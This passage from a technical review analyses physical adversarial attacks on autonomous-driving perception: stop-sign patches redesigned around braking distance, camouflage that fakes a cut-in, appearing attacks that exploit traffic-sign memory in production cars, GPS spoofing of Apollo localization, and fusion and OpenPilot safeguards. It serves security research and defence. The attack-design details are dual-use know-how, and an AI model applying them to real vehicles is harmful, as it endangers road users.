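Some patches do work across a whole approach. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested an A4 print worn on a pedestrian's chest as a car approached from 20 m at about 7 km/h. A detector run on phone video from the car found the pedestrian reliably with a blank sheet and failed completely with the patch. A car at 7 km/h can stop within a metre, so the patch worked at every distance where the car would need to start braking. At 25 mph (about 40 km/h), a car that brakes gently reaches its braking point only three frames after the 20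 m mark. The outcome would depend mostly on what the detector had found beyond 20 m, which the test did not examine.

### Five attacks and no missed stops

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks work at the distances where they need to work. They picked the most effective published attack for each of four detectors and added a fifth attack-detector pair for comparison. They used RP2, the method behind the 2018 stickers, against YOLOv2. They used SIB, a 2019 method, against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, a slower and usually more accurate detector. They used FTE, a 2022 method, against YOLOv3 and YOLOv5.

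Earlier tests had mostly moved the camera straight towards the sign. Wang and colleagues instead printed full-size signs, set them at the roadside and filmed along the direction of travel from 45 m down to 4 m. They divided this stretch into nine bands, each 5 m long except the last, and ran the detectors on at least 400 frames from each band. This gave them a detection rate for each band, with and without the attack.

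They then used these rates in a driving simulator. For each simulated frame, their program either passed on the sign's true position or dropped it at random, according to the measured rate for that distance. The rest of the driving system, which ran normally, consisted of a Kalman-filter tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner, the speed controller from the driver-assistance system openpilot and a standard steering controller. The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs per setting from different starting positions.

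Across the nine bands, RP2 hid the sign from YOLOv2 in an average of 71.2% of frames. FTE averaged 53.3% with YOLOv3 and 41.0% with YOLOv5, while SIB averaged 53.1% with YOLOv3 and 5.2% with Faster R-CNN. The car did not cross the stop line in any run.

The detection rates by distance explain most of this. Each cell gives the share of frames in which the detector found the unaltered sign, followed by the share in which it found the attacked sign.

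| Distance | YOLOv2, RP2 | YOLOv3, SIB | YOLOv5, FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% / 58% | 100% / 94% | 100% / 91% |
| 5–10 m | 100% / 90% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71% / 76% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31% / 35% | 100% / 90% | 100% / 100% |
| 20–25 m | 0% / 0% | 80% / 38% | 99% / 88% |
| 25–30 m | 0% / 0% | 12% / 0% | 89% / 48% |
| 30–35 m | 0% / 0% | 7% / 0% | 52% / 4% |
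| 35–40 m | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 25% / 0% |
| 40–45 m | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Wang and colleagues use the example of the SIB attack on YOLOv3 at 30 mph, where the car needs about 15 m to stop. Between 20 and 15 m, the detector still finds the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames. If misses are independent, the chance that it misses the sign in all of any given six frames is less than one in a million, so an existing track would almost certainly be kept with R = 6. The attack is much stronger beyond 20 m, but the detector still has time to find the sign before the car must brake.

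The table also shows that the 71.2% average for RP2 is a poor measure of the attack's effect. YOLOv2 found practically no signs beyond 20 m, altered or not, so these five bands count as almost perfect success for the attack. The average over the other four bands is 35%. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The pattern did hide the sign within 10 m, but at 25 mph a car that has not begun to brake by then cannot stop in time anyway.

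### An attack designed around the braking point

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks, calling the new version SysAdv. In the optimisation, they limited the sign's sizes to the critical range and weighted each size s by 1/s² to match a real approach. They printed the new signs and repeated the whole procedure.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Per-frame success, original / redesigned | Stop-sign violations, original / redesigned |
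|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 71.2% / 87.8% | 0% / 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 53.3% / 70.4% | 0% / 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 53.3% / 70.4% | 0% / 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 41.0% / 62.3% | 0% / 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 41.0% / 62.3% | 0% / 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 41.0% / 62.3% | 0% / 100% |

Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average, a far larger change than in the per-frame rates. In an intermediate version with only the 1/s² weighting, RP2's per-frame success rose from just 71.2% to 74.2%, but the car ran the stop sign in nine of ten runs. The new pattern hid the sign in 99% of frames between 15 and 20 m, up from 65%. Its success in the last metre of the recording dropped from 42% to 4%, but this did not change the car's behaviour.

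The attack worked better at higher speed because the car has to begin braking farther from the sign. At 35 mph, it has to brake at about 20 m, and beyond that distance the redesigned FTE pattern hid the sign from YOLOv5 in at least 93% of frames. At 25 mph, the car can wait until about 10 m. Between 10 and 15 m, the pattern hid the sign in only 4% of frames, and the car stopped every time. The only violation in the table came from another version of the pattern, with extra smoothing.

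Simply training on a wider range of sizes would not have had the same effect. In a separate simulation-only test, Wang and colleagues optimised RP2 once for signs of 30 to 100 pixels and once for signs of 30 to 416 pixels. The wider range lowered the average success rate from 70.5% to 51.9%, and the resulting pattern almost never worked between 10 and 20 m. Athalye and colleagues had described this drawback, which here affected the distances that matter most for braking.

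### How far the zero extends

Wang and colleagues also tested a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from pedestrian detection. Unlike the original stop-sign attacks, it worked without any redesign, leading to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. At 35 mph, the rate was between 60% and 100%. The redesign raised the average to about 82%. An attack developed without any model of the car can therefore still succeed if the distances at which it works well happen to lie in the critical range.

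An original attack on stop signs can also succeed under other settings. Wang and colleagues repeated the test of FTE against YOLOv5 at 35 mph with different trackers and braking limits. When the car could brake at 6.0 m/s², the original attack caused no violations with any of the trackers. When the car could brake at only 3.4 m/s², the attack succeeded in 20% of runs with Apollo's H = 4 and R = 6, and in 50% with H = 3 and R = 5, the values used in the open-source system Autoware. The redesigned attack succeeded in 90% or 100% of runs in each of the four combinations of these two trackers and braking limits.

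The attack may not have caused all of those violations. A car braking gently from 35 mph needs 36 m to stop, and near that distance YOLOv5 detected even the unaltered sign in only a quarter to a half of frames. The comparison includes no runs with an unaltered sign, so it does not show how often the car would have crossed the line without an attack.

Wang and colleagues state the zero only for settings in which the car stops correctly at an unaltered sign, so it covers fewer cases than it first appears to. Their later results include only these settings, which excludes YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. YOLOv2 detects too few signs beyond 15 m to stop a faster car reliably. For RP2, the attack with the highest per-frame success, the zero therefore probably rests on ten runs at 25 mph.

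Ten runs can easily miss an occasional failure. In the 30 mph example, suppose H = 4, the camera takes 20 frames a second and missed detections are independent. Given the measured rates from 25 m inwards, the tracker would be tracking the sign by the 15 m mark in about 90% of runs. If the car ran the stop sign in the other 10%, a set of ten runs would still show no violations about a third of the time.

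Dropping detections at random is a more basic weakness, because real misses come in runs. Suppose the car passes through a band in eight frames and the detector finds the sign in half of them on average. If each frame has an independent 50% chance of a detection, the chance of four in a row is 19%. If the detector instead misses the sign in the first four frames and finds it in the last four, it always gets four in a row, and the tracker creates a track. Random dropping therefore makes an attack look better at preventing a new track than it may be. For a sign that already has a track, random dropping makes the attack look less effective than it may be, because it breaks up the long runs of misses that would delete the track.

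The reproductions also vary in quality. None of the original developers supplied code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt RP2 and FTE. For SIB they used sign images from its developers, but these worked on Faster R-CNN only beyond 40 m, perhaps because the trained network differed from the one the developers had attacked. The RP2 copy seems sound. When filmed as in the 2018 study, it hid the sign in 61.0% of frames, compared with 63.5% in the original. At the roadside, the same attack succeeded only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 m. A poor copy cannot explain that drop, and the most likely reason is the change in viewing geometry.

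The study is good evidence that an average per-frame rate can hide where an attack works, but weaker evidence about how often any particular attack would fail on a road.

### When the changing view does the work

All of these attackers treated the changing view as an obstacle, but *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to create the error. A fixed pattern on a vehicle's bodywork shifts the detector's estimate of the vehicle's position by an amount that depends on the viewing angle. As another car drives past, the angle changes and the shift grows, so the tracker receives positions that drift steadily to one side, as if the vehicle were starting to cut in. Gates and filters let such a drift through. The attack needs no screen or projector to change the pattern.

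Ju and colleagues tested the idea on 220 scenes from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. They rendered the pattern onto a vehicle in three consecutive frames of each scene and ran three detectors that estimate positions in 3D. They fed each detector's output to two combinations of tracker, prediction module and planner. They counted an attack as successful if the planned braking reached 3.0 m/s² within the three frames.

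For the two most common situations, an SUV or a sedan ahead on the right and travelling the same way, the researchers optimised each pattern on four fifths of the scenes and tested it on the rest. The false sideways shift averaged 0.12 m in the first frame, 0.29 m in the second and 0.52 m in the third, and it grew from frame to frame in 71% of cases. This shift led to an average error of about 3 m in the vehicle's predicted path. The planner braked hard in 55.3% of cases with one combination of modules and in 62.2% with the other.

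The change in viewing angle seems to matter. In a test with one of the detectors, Ju and colleagues stopped selecting sequences with a large change in angle. The final shift fell from 0.68 m to 0.48 m, and hard braking fell from 57.5% to 35.0% with the first combination and from 65.0% to 51.7% with the second. The effect was also stronger when the vehicle was closer and when the two vehicles' speeds were more similar, at least for patterns made for one particular situation.

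The paper's highest figure, 87.5%, comes from a much easier test, in which Ju and colleagues optimised the pattern on the same eight van scenes they tested it on. Patterns also worked poorly on detectors they were not made for, where the final shift was at most 0.13 m, so an attacker would need to know which detector the car uses.

Nobody painted a real vehicle for the study, and the planner could not change how the recorded car moved. In traffic, hard braking would slow the car's approach, so the viewing angle would change less between frames. This might make the false motion fade, but three recorded frames are too few to tell.

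## Sign memory in production cars

Some production cars keep a detected traffic sign in memory until they have driven past it, which is much longer than a tracker would keep it. This makes it harder to hide a real sign from the car and easier to make the car report a false one.

Traffic sign recognition reads signs with the front camera and shows them to the driver on the dashboard. Two early studies reported successful attacks on it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a production car as it drove by. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which introduced the FTE attack, reported that a new car did not display the limit when it drove past an altered 40 km/h sign. Neither study showed whether the attacks would work on other cars.

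### Thirty combinations, two successes

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from leading US brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). To keep the cars anonymous, they list five models, including one they did not test, and call the tested cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both, for a total of five functions to attack.

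The researchers did not have access to the cars' own models, so they designed the patterns on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on transfer, the tendency of a pattern made for one model to fool another. Three hiding attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE), two surrogates and five functions gave 30 combinations.

The tests took place in sunshine on the roof of a car park. Each car started about 50 m from the sign, too far away to detect even an unaltered sign, and drove past it at 5 mph, the roof's speed limit. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. Every combination had three runs. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

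In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. The other two attacks, an RP2 pattern made on Faster R-CNN and a SIB pattern made on YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. Neither method worked on C2's speed limit function, and FTE failed on every car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transfer to other models.

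The two averages measure different things, because the original papers mostly counted frames and the new study counted whole drives. Each combination was also tested only three times, and an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three runs. But 28 combinations failed every run, 84 runs in total, so few of them can have been that effective.

### A sign hidden for a minute

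To find out why the attacks did so badly, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested how long the cars keep a sign in memory. They parked each car, showed it an unaltered sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign again. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where the sign had stood. If the sign was still in memory, the display would change as the car passed that spot: a stop sign symbol would disappear, or a speed limit would appear.

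C2, C3 and C4 passed this test in every run, even when the sign had been visible for one second and hidden for 60, but C1 never passed. The three cars must have stored the sign's position as well as its type. They are unlikely to have relied on a map, because the researchers had put the signs on the roof themselves.

The study calls this spatial memorization. Tracks usually expire within about three seconds of the last detection, but these cars keep a sign in memory until they pass it. The longest wait tested was 60 seconds, so the memory may last longer. The design makes sense for ordinary driving. A stop sign applies until the car reaches it, even if a truck blocks the view, and a new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards.

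### Every chance or any chance

Suppose the car has n chances to detect and store a sign during an approach, and an attack succeeds at each with probability p. A hiding attack has to succeed every time, because a single detection puts the sign in memory. If the chances are independent, its overall success rate is

pⁿ.

An appearing attack has to succeed only once. It fails at every chance with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so its overall success rate is

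1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.9 and n = 20, hiding succeeds about 12% of the time and appearing nearly 100%.

| Success at each chance | Hiding, n = 5 | Appearing, n = 5 | Hiding, n = 20 | Appearing, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% | under 0.001% | 88% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% | under 0.001% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% | 12% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 95% | over 99.9% | 82% | over 99.9% |

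An attack needs a 96.6% success rate at each chance the car has to detect a sign to have a 50% probability of hiding it through all 20 chances. Creating a false sign with the same probability over 20 chances takes a success rate of only 3.4% at each.

A hiding attack that at first fails against a tracker can still succeed later if it causes R misses in a row, but it cannot recover from even one early failure against a car with spatial memory.

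### Grouping frames into chances

Neighbouring frames are not independent, so Wang, Xie and colleagues count one chance per interval of length t, the shortest time in which the car can memorise a sign. A car at speed v travels vt in that time, so if it would detect an unaltered sign from distance d, it has n = d/(vt) chances.

The researchers measure an attack's success rate separately in several distance bands. With b bands of equal length and a rate of fᵢ in band i, each band contains n/b chances, and the two system-level rates are

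SysHA = f₁^(n/b) × f₂^(n/b) × … × f_b^(n/b) for hiding, and

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(n/b) × (1 − f₂)^(n/b) × … × (1 − f_b)^(n/b) for appearing.

This only partly relaxes the independence assumption. Frames within one stretch of length vt count as one chance, no matter how similar they are, and the success rate can vary with distance. But the formulas still treat the stretches as independent.

If an attack never works in the first of two bands and always works in the second, its average success rate is 50%. On a car with this memory, a hiding attack with those results succeeds 0% of the time, and an appearing attack succeeds 100% of the time.

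The result also depends heavily on t, and the memory test showed only that t is at most one second. If an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames at every distance and the car drives the last 30 m at 25 mph, a t of 1 second gives the car 2.7 chances to detect the sign, and the attack succeeds 75% of the time. With t = 0.05 seconds, which is one frame at 20 frames a second, the car has 54 chances and the attack succeeds 0.35% of the time. The published figures average over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

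Some commercial systems accept a sign very quickly. In *MobilBye* (2019), a speed limit sign projected for 100 milliseconds fooled a Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance camera, but shorter projections failed. With t = 0.1 seconds, the attack in the example above would succeed about 6% of the time.

Another weakness is that the formulas use the share of frames in which an attack succeeds as its probability of success at each opportunity. If a car must detect a sign without interruption for a full second before memorising it, an attack that hides the sign in every other frame will always prevent this, but the formula gives the attack only a 50% chance of success in each one-second stretch.

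### The earlier attacks again

Wang, Xie and colleagues printed stop signs for all three hiding attacks and tested them outdoors at distances of up to 30 m. They tried each attack on the detector it was made for and on six others.

| Attack | Frames hidden, own detector | SysHA, own detector | Frames hidden, six others | SysHA, six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
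| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack that is weak in just one or two distance ranges can have a much lower overall success rate. RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 m, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m. FTE hid it in only 3% of frames between 15 and 20 m.

However, some of these late detections would leave the car too little distance to stop. If a car at 25 mph first memorises the sign 8 m from the line, it can no longer stop in time, but the attack still counts as a failure because the symbol appears before the car passes the sign. For stop signs, a low SysHA is therefore better evidence that the car will display the sign than that it will stop in time.

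The same memory makes appearing attacks more effective. On SIB's own detector, its hiding version succeeded in 87.1% of frames and its appearing version in 29.1%. With memory included, the success rates are 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. On the six other detectors, the rates with memory are 12.4% and 64.2%. Hiding has to succeed at every chance and appearing only once, so appearing does at least as well whenever the two have equal success rates in every band.

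Memory also changes which improvements to an attack are worthwhile. One design change raised the per-frame success rate of an RP2 appearing attack from 67.6% to 82.8%. With memory included, the same change raised the success rate only from 98.2% to 100%.

### False signs on real dashboards

Later tests of an appearing attack on production cars had much higher success rates. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues drove two production cars past printed patterns that looked like graffiti or advertising. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario. The researchers moved the car away after each run to clear its memory.

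Ma and colleagues did not test the memory's contribution separately. At night, their false stop sign fooled a detector in only 47.8% of frames, and they argue that memory could raise this to 100% at the system level. The direction of this claim is plausible, since five independent chances at that rate would give a 96% probability of at least one success. But the 100% is an inference, because they tested the production cars on a sunny afternoon and with other signs.

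A false sign can also appear on the display without affecting how the car drives. In a simulator, Ma and colleagues compared their false stop sign with three earlier patterns, in ten runs each. The car stopped in all ten runs with their sign and in none with the earlier patterns. They explain that the detector recognised the earlier patterns only at short range, too late to influence the car's decision. The "any chance" rule therefore holds for whether a false sign enters memory, but a false stop sign must also enter it early enough for the car to brake.

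A brief false sign can still make a production car stop. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for a fraction of a second, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. They used an ordinary picture of a stop sign, not an adversarial pattern, and the test does not show how long the sign stayed in the car's memory.

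### Memory is not the whole explanation

C1 has no spatial memory, but it resisted all six attacks. C2 has spatial memory, and it was the only car that any attack fooled. Memory therefore cannot be the only reason the attacks failed, and for C1 the most likely cause is poor transfer from the surrogate models. Poor transfer may also explain many of the failed attacks on the other three cars. If a pattern does not fool a car's detector, the car will display the sign with or without spatial memory.

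Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that memory may still be a major factor. They point out that memory lowers the three attacks' average success on the six other detectors from 39.1% to 12.6%, which is closer to the 6.67% on real cars. This is weak evidence, because poor transfer alone could produce an equally low figure. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed to switch off a car's memory or record what its detector found in each frame.

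The slow driving may have contributed too. If t is one second, a car at 5 mph has about 13 chances to memorise the sign over the last 30 m, compared with fewer than three at 25 mph. The attack has to hide the sign every time. If it has a 90% chance of doing so each time, it would work in 24% of the slow drives and 75% of the faster ones. A moderately strong attack could therefore fail on the roof and work on a road. The two attacks that fooled C2 probably hid the sign almost continuously.

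The researchers had to rebuild all three attacks, with advice from the original developers, and the copies may also have been weaker than the originals. The rebuilt FTE pattern hid a stop sign from YOLOv5 in 47.5% of frames. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* had reported 96.5% in a driving test, although with a speed limit sign and a detector trained on other data. FTE's failure on all four cars therefore does not disprove its earlier success on a different car.

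An observer cannot answer these questions from the dashboard. When a car displays the sign despite an attack, its detector may have found the sign in every frame or in only a few. When the car does not display the sign, the detector may have missed it or mistaken it for another sign, or a later check may have rejected it. The display gives even less information about speed limits, because these cars show a limit only when they pass the sign, no matter when they detected it. The display also does not show whether the car would have used the sign to control its speed.

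## Other sensors, emergency braking and the driver

Trackers, filters and sign memory all rely on the output of one camera's detector. They can fill gaps and smooth out jumps in that output, but they cannot correct a detector that is wrong for the whole approach. A radar, a lidar or a driver watching the road can supply the correct information, but this helps only if the attack has not affected that source too and the car acts on the information.

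### A weighted average of two sensors

Suppose a camera and a radar both measure the distance to the car ahead. The camera returns z₁ with an error variance of σ₁², and the radar returns z₂ with an error variance of σ₂². If the two errors are independent and average to zero, the most precise weighted average of the two is

x = (z₁/σ₁² + z₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Each sensor's weight is inversely proportional to its variance. A Kalman update of a single quantity weights the filter's prediction and the new measurement by the same rule.

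When distance estimates are weighted by inverse variance, an attack on one sensor has less effect if that sensor has less weight. If the camera's standard deviation is 2 m and the radar's is 0.5 m, the inverse variances are 0.25 and 4, so the camera gets 6% of the weight. A patch that makes the camera place the car 10 m too far away then shifts the combined estimate by only 0.6 m. If the two sensors were equally precise, the shift would be 5 m.

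This protection can fail even when the second sensor works perfectly. If the camera model underestimates its uncertainty and outputs a standard deviation of 0.25 m, its weight rises to 80% and the estimate is wrong by 8 m. A system with an outlier test may also discard one of two readings that differ by 10 m. Discarding the camera's reading removes the error, but discarding the radar's leaves the full 10 m. The system can't tell from the two readings alone which is wrong, so it has to compare them with something else, such as its own earlier estimate, which a slow drift may already have shifted.

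Averaging also doesn't remove an error that both sensors share. If both place the car 10 m too far away, so does the combined estimate, whatever the weights. If each sensor's error has variance σ² and the two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. This is half of one sensor's variance when ρ = 0 and equal to it when ρ = 1.

The rule for combining sensor outputs matters most when the system decides whether an object exists. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian from the camera in 70% of frames and the lidar independently misses the pedestrian in 5%. A system that accepts an object when either sensor detects it misses the pedestrian in 3.5% of frames, compared with 71.5% if both sensors must agree. Requiring agreement works better against attacks that make a nonexistent object appear, because they then have to fool both sensors.

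### When the false source takes over

In GPS spoofing, an attacker transmits false satellite signals to shift a receiver's position. This attacks a sensor rather than perturbing an image, but it is a well-measured example of how fusion can fail. In 2020, many researchers expected fusion to defeat spoofing. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied the localization module of Baidu Apollo. Its Kalman filter combines motion sensors with a GPS position once a second and a position from matching lidar scans to a map five times a second.

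For each possible starting point in a four-minute recording of a real drive, the researchers searched exhaustively for the false positions that would shift the estimate furthest sideways within ten seconds. In 71% of these ten-second windows, the largest shift was less than 50 cm, short of the roughly 90 cm needed to leave a local road. In 14%, it was more than 2 m. In those windows the deviation grew exponentially, as it does when GPS is the filter's only source of position, and later in the window the filter was rejecting the correct lidar positions as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

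In a simplified calculation, the first false GPS position can shift the estimate by at most 6 cm, because the filter's outlier test rejects anything that would move it much further. Five lidar positions follow before the next GPS reading. If each removes half of the remaining error, only about 2 mm is left. But if the lidar matching reports a high uncertainty, the filter gives the lidar positions less weight. If each then removes only a tenth of the remaining error, 3.5 cm is left, and the next false GPS position adds to it. Eventually the estimate is so far from the true position that the filter rejects the lidar positions as outliers, and nothing corrects the estimate.

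The recordings support this explanation. Of four possible factors, two were strongly associated with take-over: the filter's uncertainty at the start of the window and the uncertainty of the lidar position. Ordinary sensor noise and imperfect map matching raise both. In an artificial recording without noise, the largest shift was under 8 cm. The attacker cannot see or control when the filter is uncertain. Spoofing at random pushed the estimate off the road in only 3.7% of attempts and into the opposite lane in 0.2%.

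Shen and colleagues therefore designed an attack that waits until the car's own movement reveals such a period. When the attack could last two minutes, at least 97% of attempts to make the car leave the road and at least 91.3% of attempts to make it reach the opposite lane succeeded on each of six recordings. For these rates, the researchers tried many settings on each recording and used the best. With settings chosen beforehand, the average success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%.

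A later defence, described in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023), compares the fused position with a source that the attack did not reach, the lane lines detected by a camera. If the two disagree, the car stops in its lane. The check caught every attack in the researchers' recordings without a false alarm, and it also worked on a full-size test vehicle. It needs visible lane lines, but of 1,813 attempted attacks in the recordings, only 15 reached their goal on stretches without lane lines. When an attacker who knew about the defence tried to stay undetected, the deviation remained too small to reach the attack's goals. The researchers did not consider an attacker who falsifies GPS and the lane lines at the same time.

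### Camera with lidar or radar

Perception systems also combine sensors to detect other road users. Zhang and colleagues describe this fusion as a significant challenge for attacks on a single sensor. Yet of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in their survey, researchers had tested only four against a system with fusion.

Modern fusion networks merge learned features from each sensor instead of calculating an explicit average, and training determines how much each sensor counts. Researchers can measure this by degrading one sensor at a time. BEVFusion, a network that combines cameras and lidar, relies heavily on the lidar. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) found that it remained robust when the camera was blocked but the lidar was clean. In *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025), a narrower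 lidar view cut BEVFusion's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, from 67.9% to 46.4%. This dependence should limit the effect of a patch that fools only the camera. However, the false information from a patch may disrupt the network more than the loss of information from a blocked camera.

Networks that combine cameras and radar tend to rely on the camera. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two such object detectors and three depth-estimation networks in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. Strong vertical motion blur in the front camera image lowered both detectors' mean average precision by about 25%, while removing 70% of the radar points lowered it by only about 3%. One depth network's average error rose 3.5-fold under the mildest version of the same blur, but by only 3% without most of the radar points.

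Zhou and colleagues explain that these detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image first and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If the camera misses a car, the detector may discard the radar's measurements of it. Radar in such a design can improve the position estimate for a detected object but is a poor backup when the camera misses one. The tests applied blur and lens distortion to recorded data, so they measure how much the detectors depend on the camera but not how an optimised patch would perform.

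Attackers can exploit the same weaknesses that affect the weighted average. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2022 attack that falsified only lidar data and defeated all eight perception algorithms in its test, including some that also used cameras. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attack's designers placed the false data where it would make the lidar dominate the fused result. Other attacks use a physical object whose shape misleads both camera and lidar, so the two sensors share the error. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) generates such objects and reports that they work on several camera-only and camera-lidar detectors, but notes that fusion makes it harder to attack all the sensors at once.

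Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated an attacker who gives the camera and the lidar the same false object at the same place. The perception model accepted the object in 342 of 400 recorded scenes (85.5%). But the false objects were copies of real cars and pedestrians from other scenes, inserted directly into the data, and a working detector should find those. The result confirms that agreement between sensors is no protection when both are wrong, but it does not show that an attacker could produce two matching signals on a road, timed to within a fraction of a second, for a moving car.

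### A false distance in OpenPilot

Many cars also have automatic emergency braking, which acts separately from normal speed control. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested how much it helps. They connected a driving simulator in a closed loop with OpenPilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead but requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over.

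The simulated car travels at 50 mph and catches up with slower traffic. In the six scenarios, the car ahead

- drives at a steady 30 mph,
- speeds up from 30 to 40 mph,
- slows from 40 to 30 mph,
- brakes suddenly to a stop,
- drives steadily while another car cuts in, or
- changes lane and reveals a second car in front of it.

The researchers changed the output of OpenPilot's perception model directly, by amounts taken from earlier patch studies, rather than putting a patch in the simulator. To mimic a patch on the car ahead, they made that car appear 10 m too far away once its true distance fell below 80 m. The error rose to 15 m below 25 m and to 38 m below 20 m. To mimic a patch on the road, they applied a 3% change to the curvature of the path the car should follow. A third, mixed attack combined both errors. With two starting distances and ten repetitions, each set of safeguards had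 360 runs, 120 for each kind of attack.

Even without an attack, the car crashed in 12 of 120 runs, ten of them in the scenario where the car ahead brakes to a stop. With an attack and no safeguards, all 360 runs ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each set of safeguards prevented. The command check blocks acceleration and braking commands outside a fixed range.

| Safeguards | False distance | False curvature | Both |
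|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Driver and command check | 45% | 45.83% | 38.33% |
| Emergency braking on compromised data | 19.17% | 40% | 25.83% |
| Emergency braking on an independent sensor | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |
| Driver, command check and braking on compromised data | 50.83% | 47.27% | 50% |
| Driver, command check and braking on an independent sensor | 100% | 53.33% | 51.67% |

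When an attack falsifies the distance to the car ahead, the independent sensor provides nearly all the protection. The emergency braking system calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance to the car ahead by the closing speed. In this study, it starts braking at 90% of full force when that time in seconds falls below the car's own speed in metres per second divided by 3.8.

If the car is travelling at 40 mph and the one ahead at 30 mph, the gap closes at 4.5 m/s. The system brakes when the calculated time to collision falls to 4.7 seconds, which happens at about 21 m if the distance is correct. With the false distance, the system calculates 36 m at that point, or about 8 seconds. It still calculates 38 m, or 8.5 seconds, when the cars touch, so it never brakes, although its formula and its brakes are working correctly.

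OpenPilot made this worse because its model stopped detecting the car ahead once the gap was down to about 2 m, and the car using OpenPilot then accelerated into it. False distances also caused the car to leave its lane or hit a vehicle beside it, partly because it took curves too fast. Without safeguards, this happened in 17.5% of the runs with a false distance.

A backup controller with correct data can still drive badly. Chen and colleagues also tested a small neural network that received correct measurements and took over when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. Under the false-distance attack, the network prevented nearly all forward collisions, but the car then left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 65.83% of runs. Overall, the network prevented 32.5% of accidents.

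### False steering and a slow driver

A false curvature was harder to deal with. No combination of safeguards prevented more than 53.33% of accidents, and an independent sensor for emergency braking added little because the distance data was already correct in these runs. Emergency braking still prevented about 40% of accidents, though only incidentally. The car often sped towards the one ahead as it drifted, and the brakes stopped it before it left its lane.

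The driver, whom the researchers simulated with fixed rules, had to correct the steering. This driver brakes in response to a collision warning, unexpected acceleration, a gap of less than a car's length, excessive speed or a car cutting in. The driver steers back to the middle of the lane after a lane departure warning or when the car is within 0.5 m of a lane line. Each response comes 2.5 seconds after its cue, and at 50 mph the car travels 56 m in that time.

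When Chen and colleagues varied the delay in runs with only the driver as a safeguard, faster reactions helped most against false steering.

| Reaction time | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53.33% | 77.5% | 70.83% |
| 2.0 s | 55% | 58.11% | 68.33% |
| 2.5 s | 40% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| 3.5 s | 41.67% | 40% | 53.33% |

Each figure comes from 120 runs, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance. But even a driver who reacted within one second failed to prevent almost half of the false-distance accidents, possibly because some of the cues come late. Once the gap is shorter than a car, a quick reaction may not prevent an accident.

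### When safeguards interfere with each other

Under the mixed attack, the driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents, but adding the command check and emergency braking lowered this to 50% or 51.67%, depending on which data the braking system used. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to emergency braking, which had the highest priority in their simulation and overrode the driver. Most of these accidents involved the car leaving its lane, which the driver handled better than emergency braking did.

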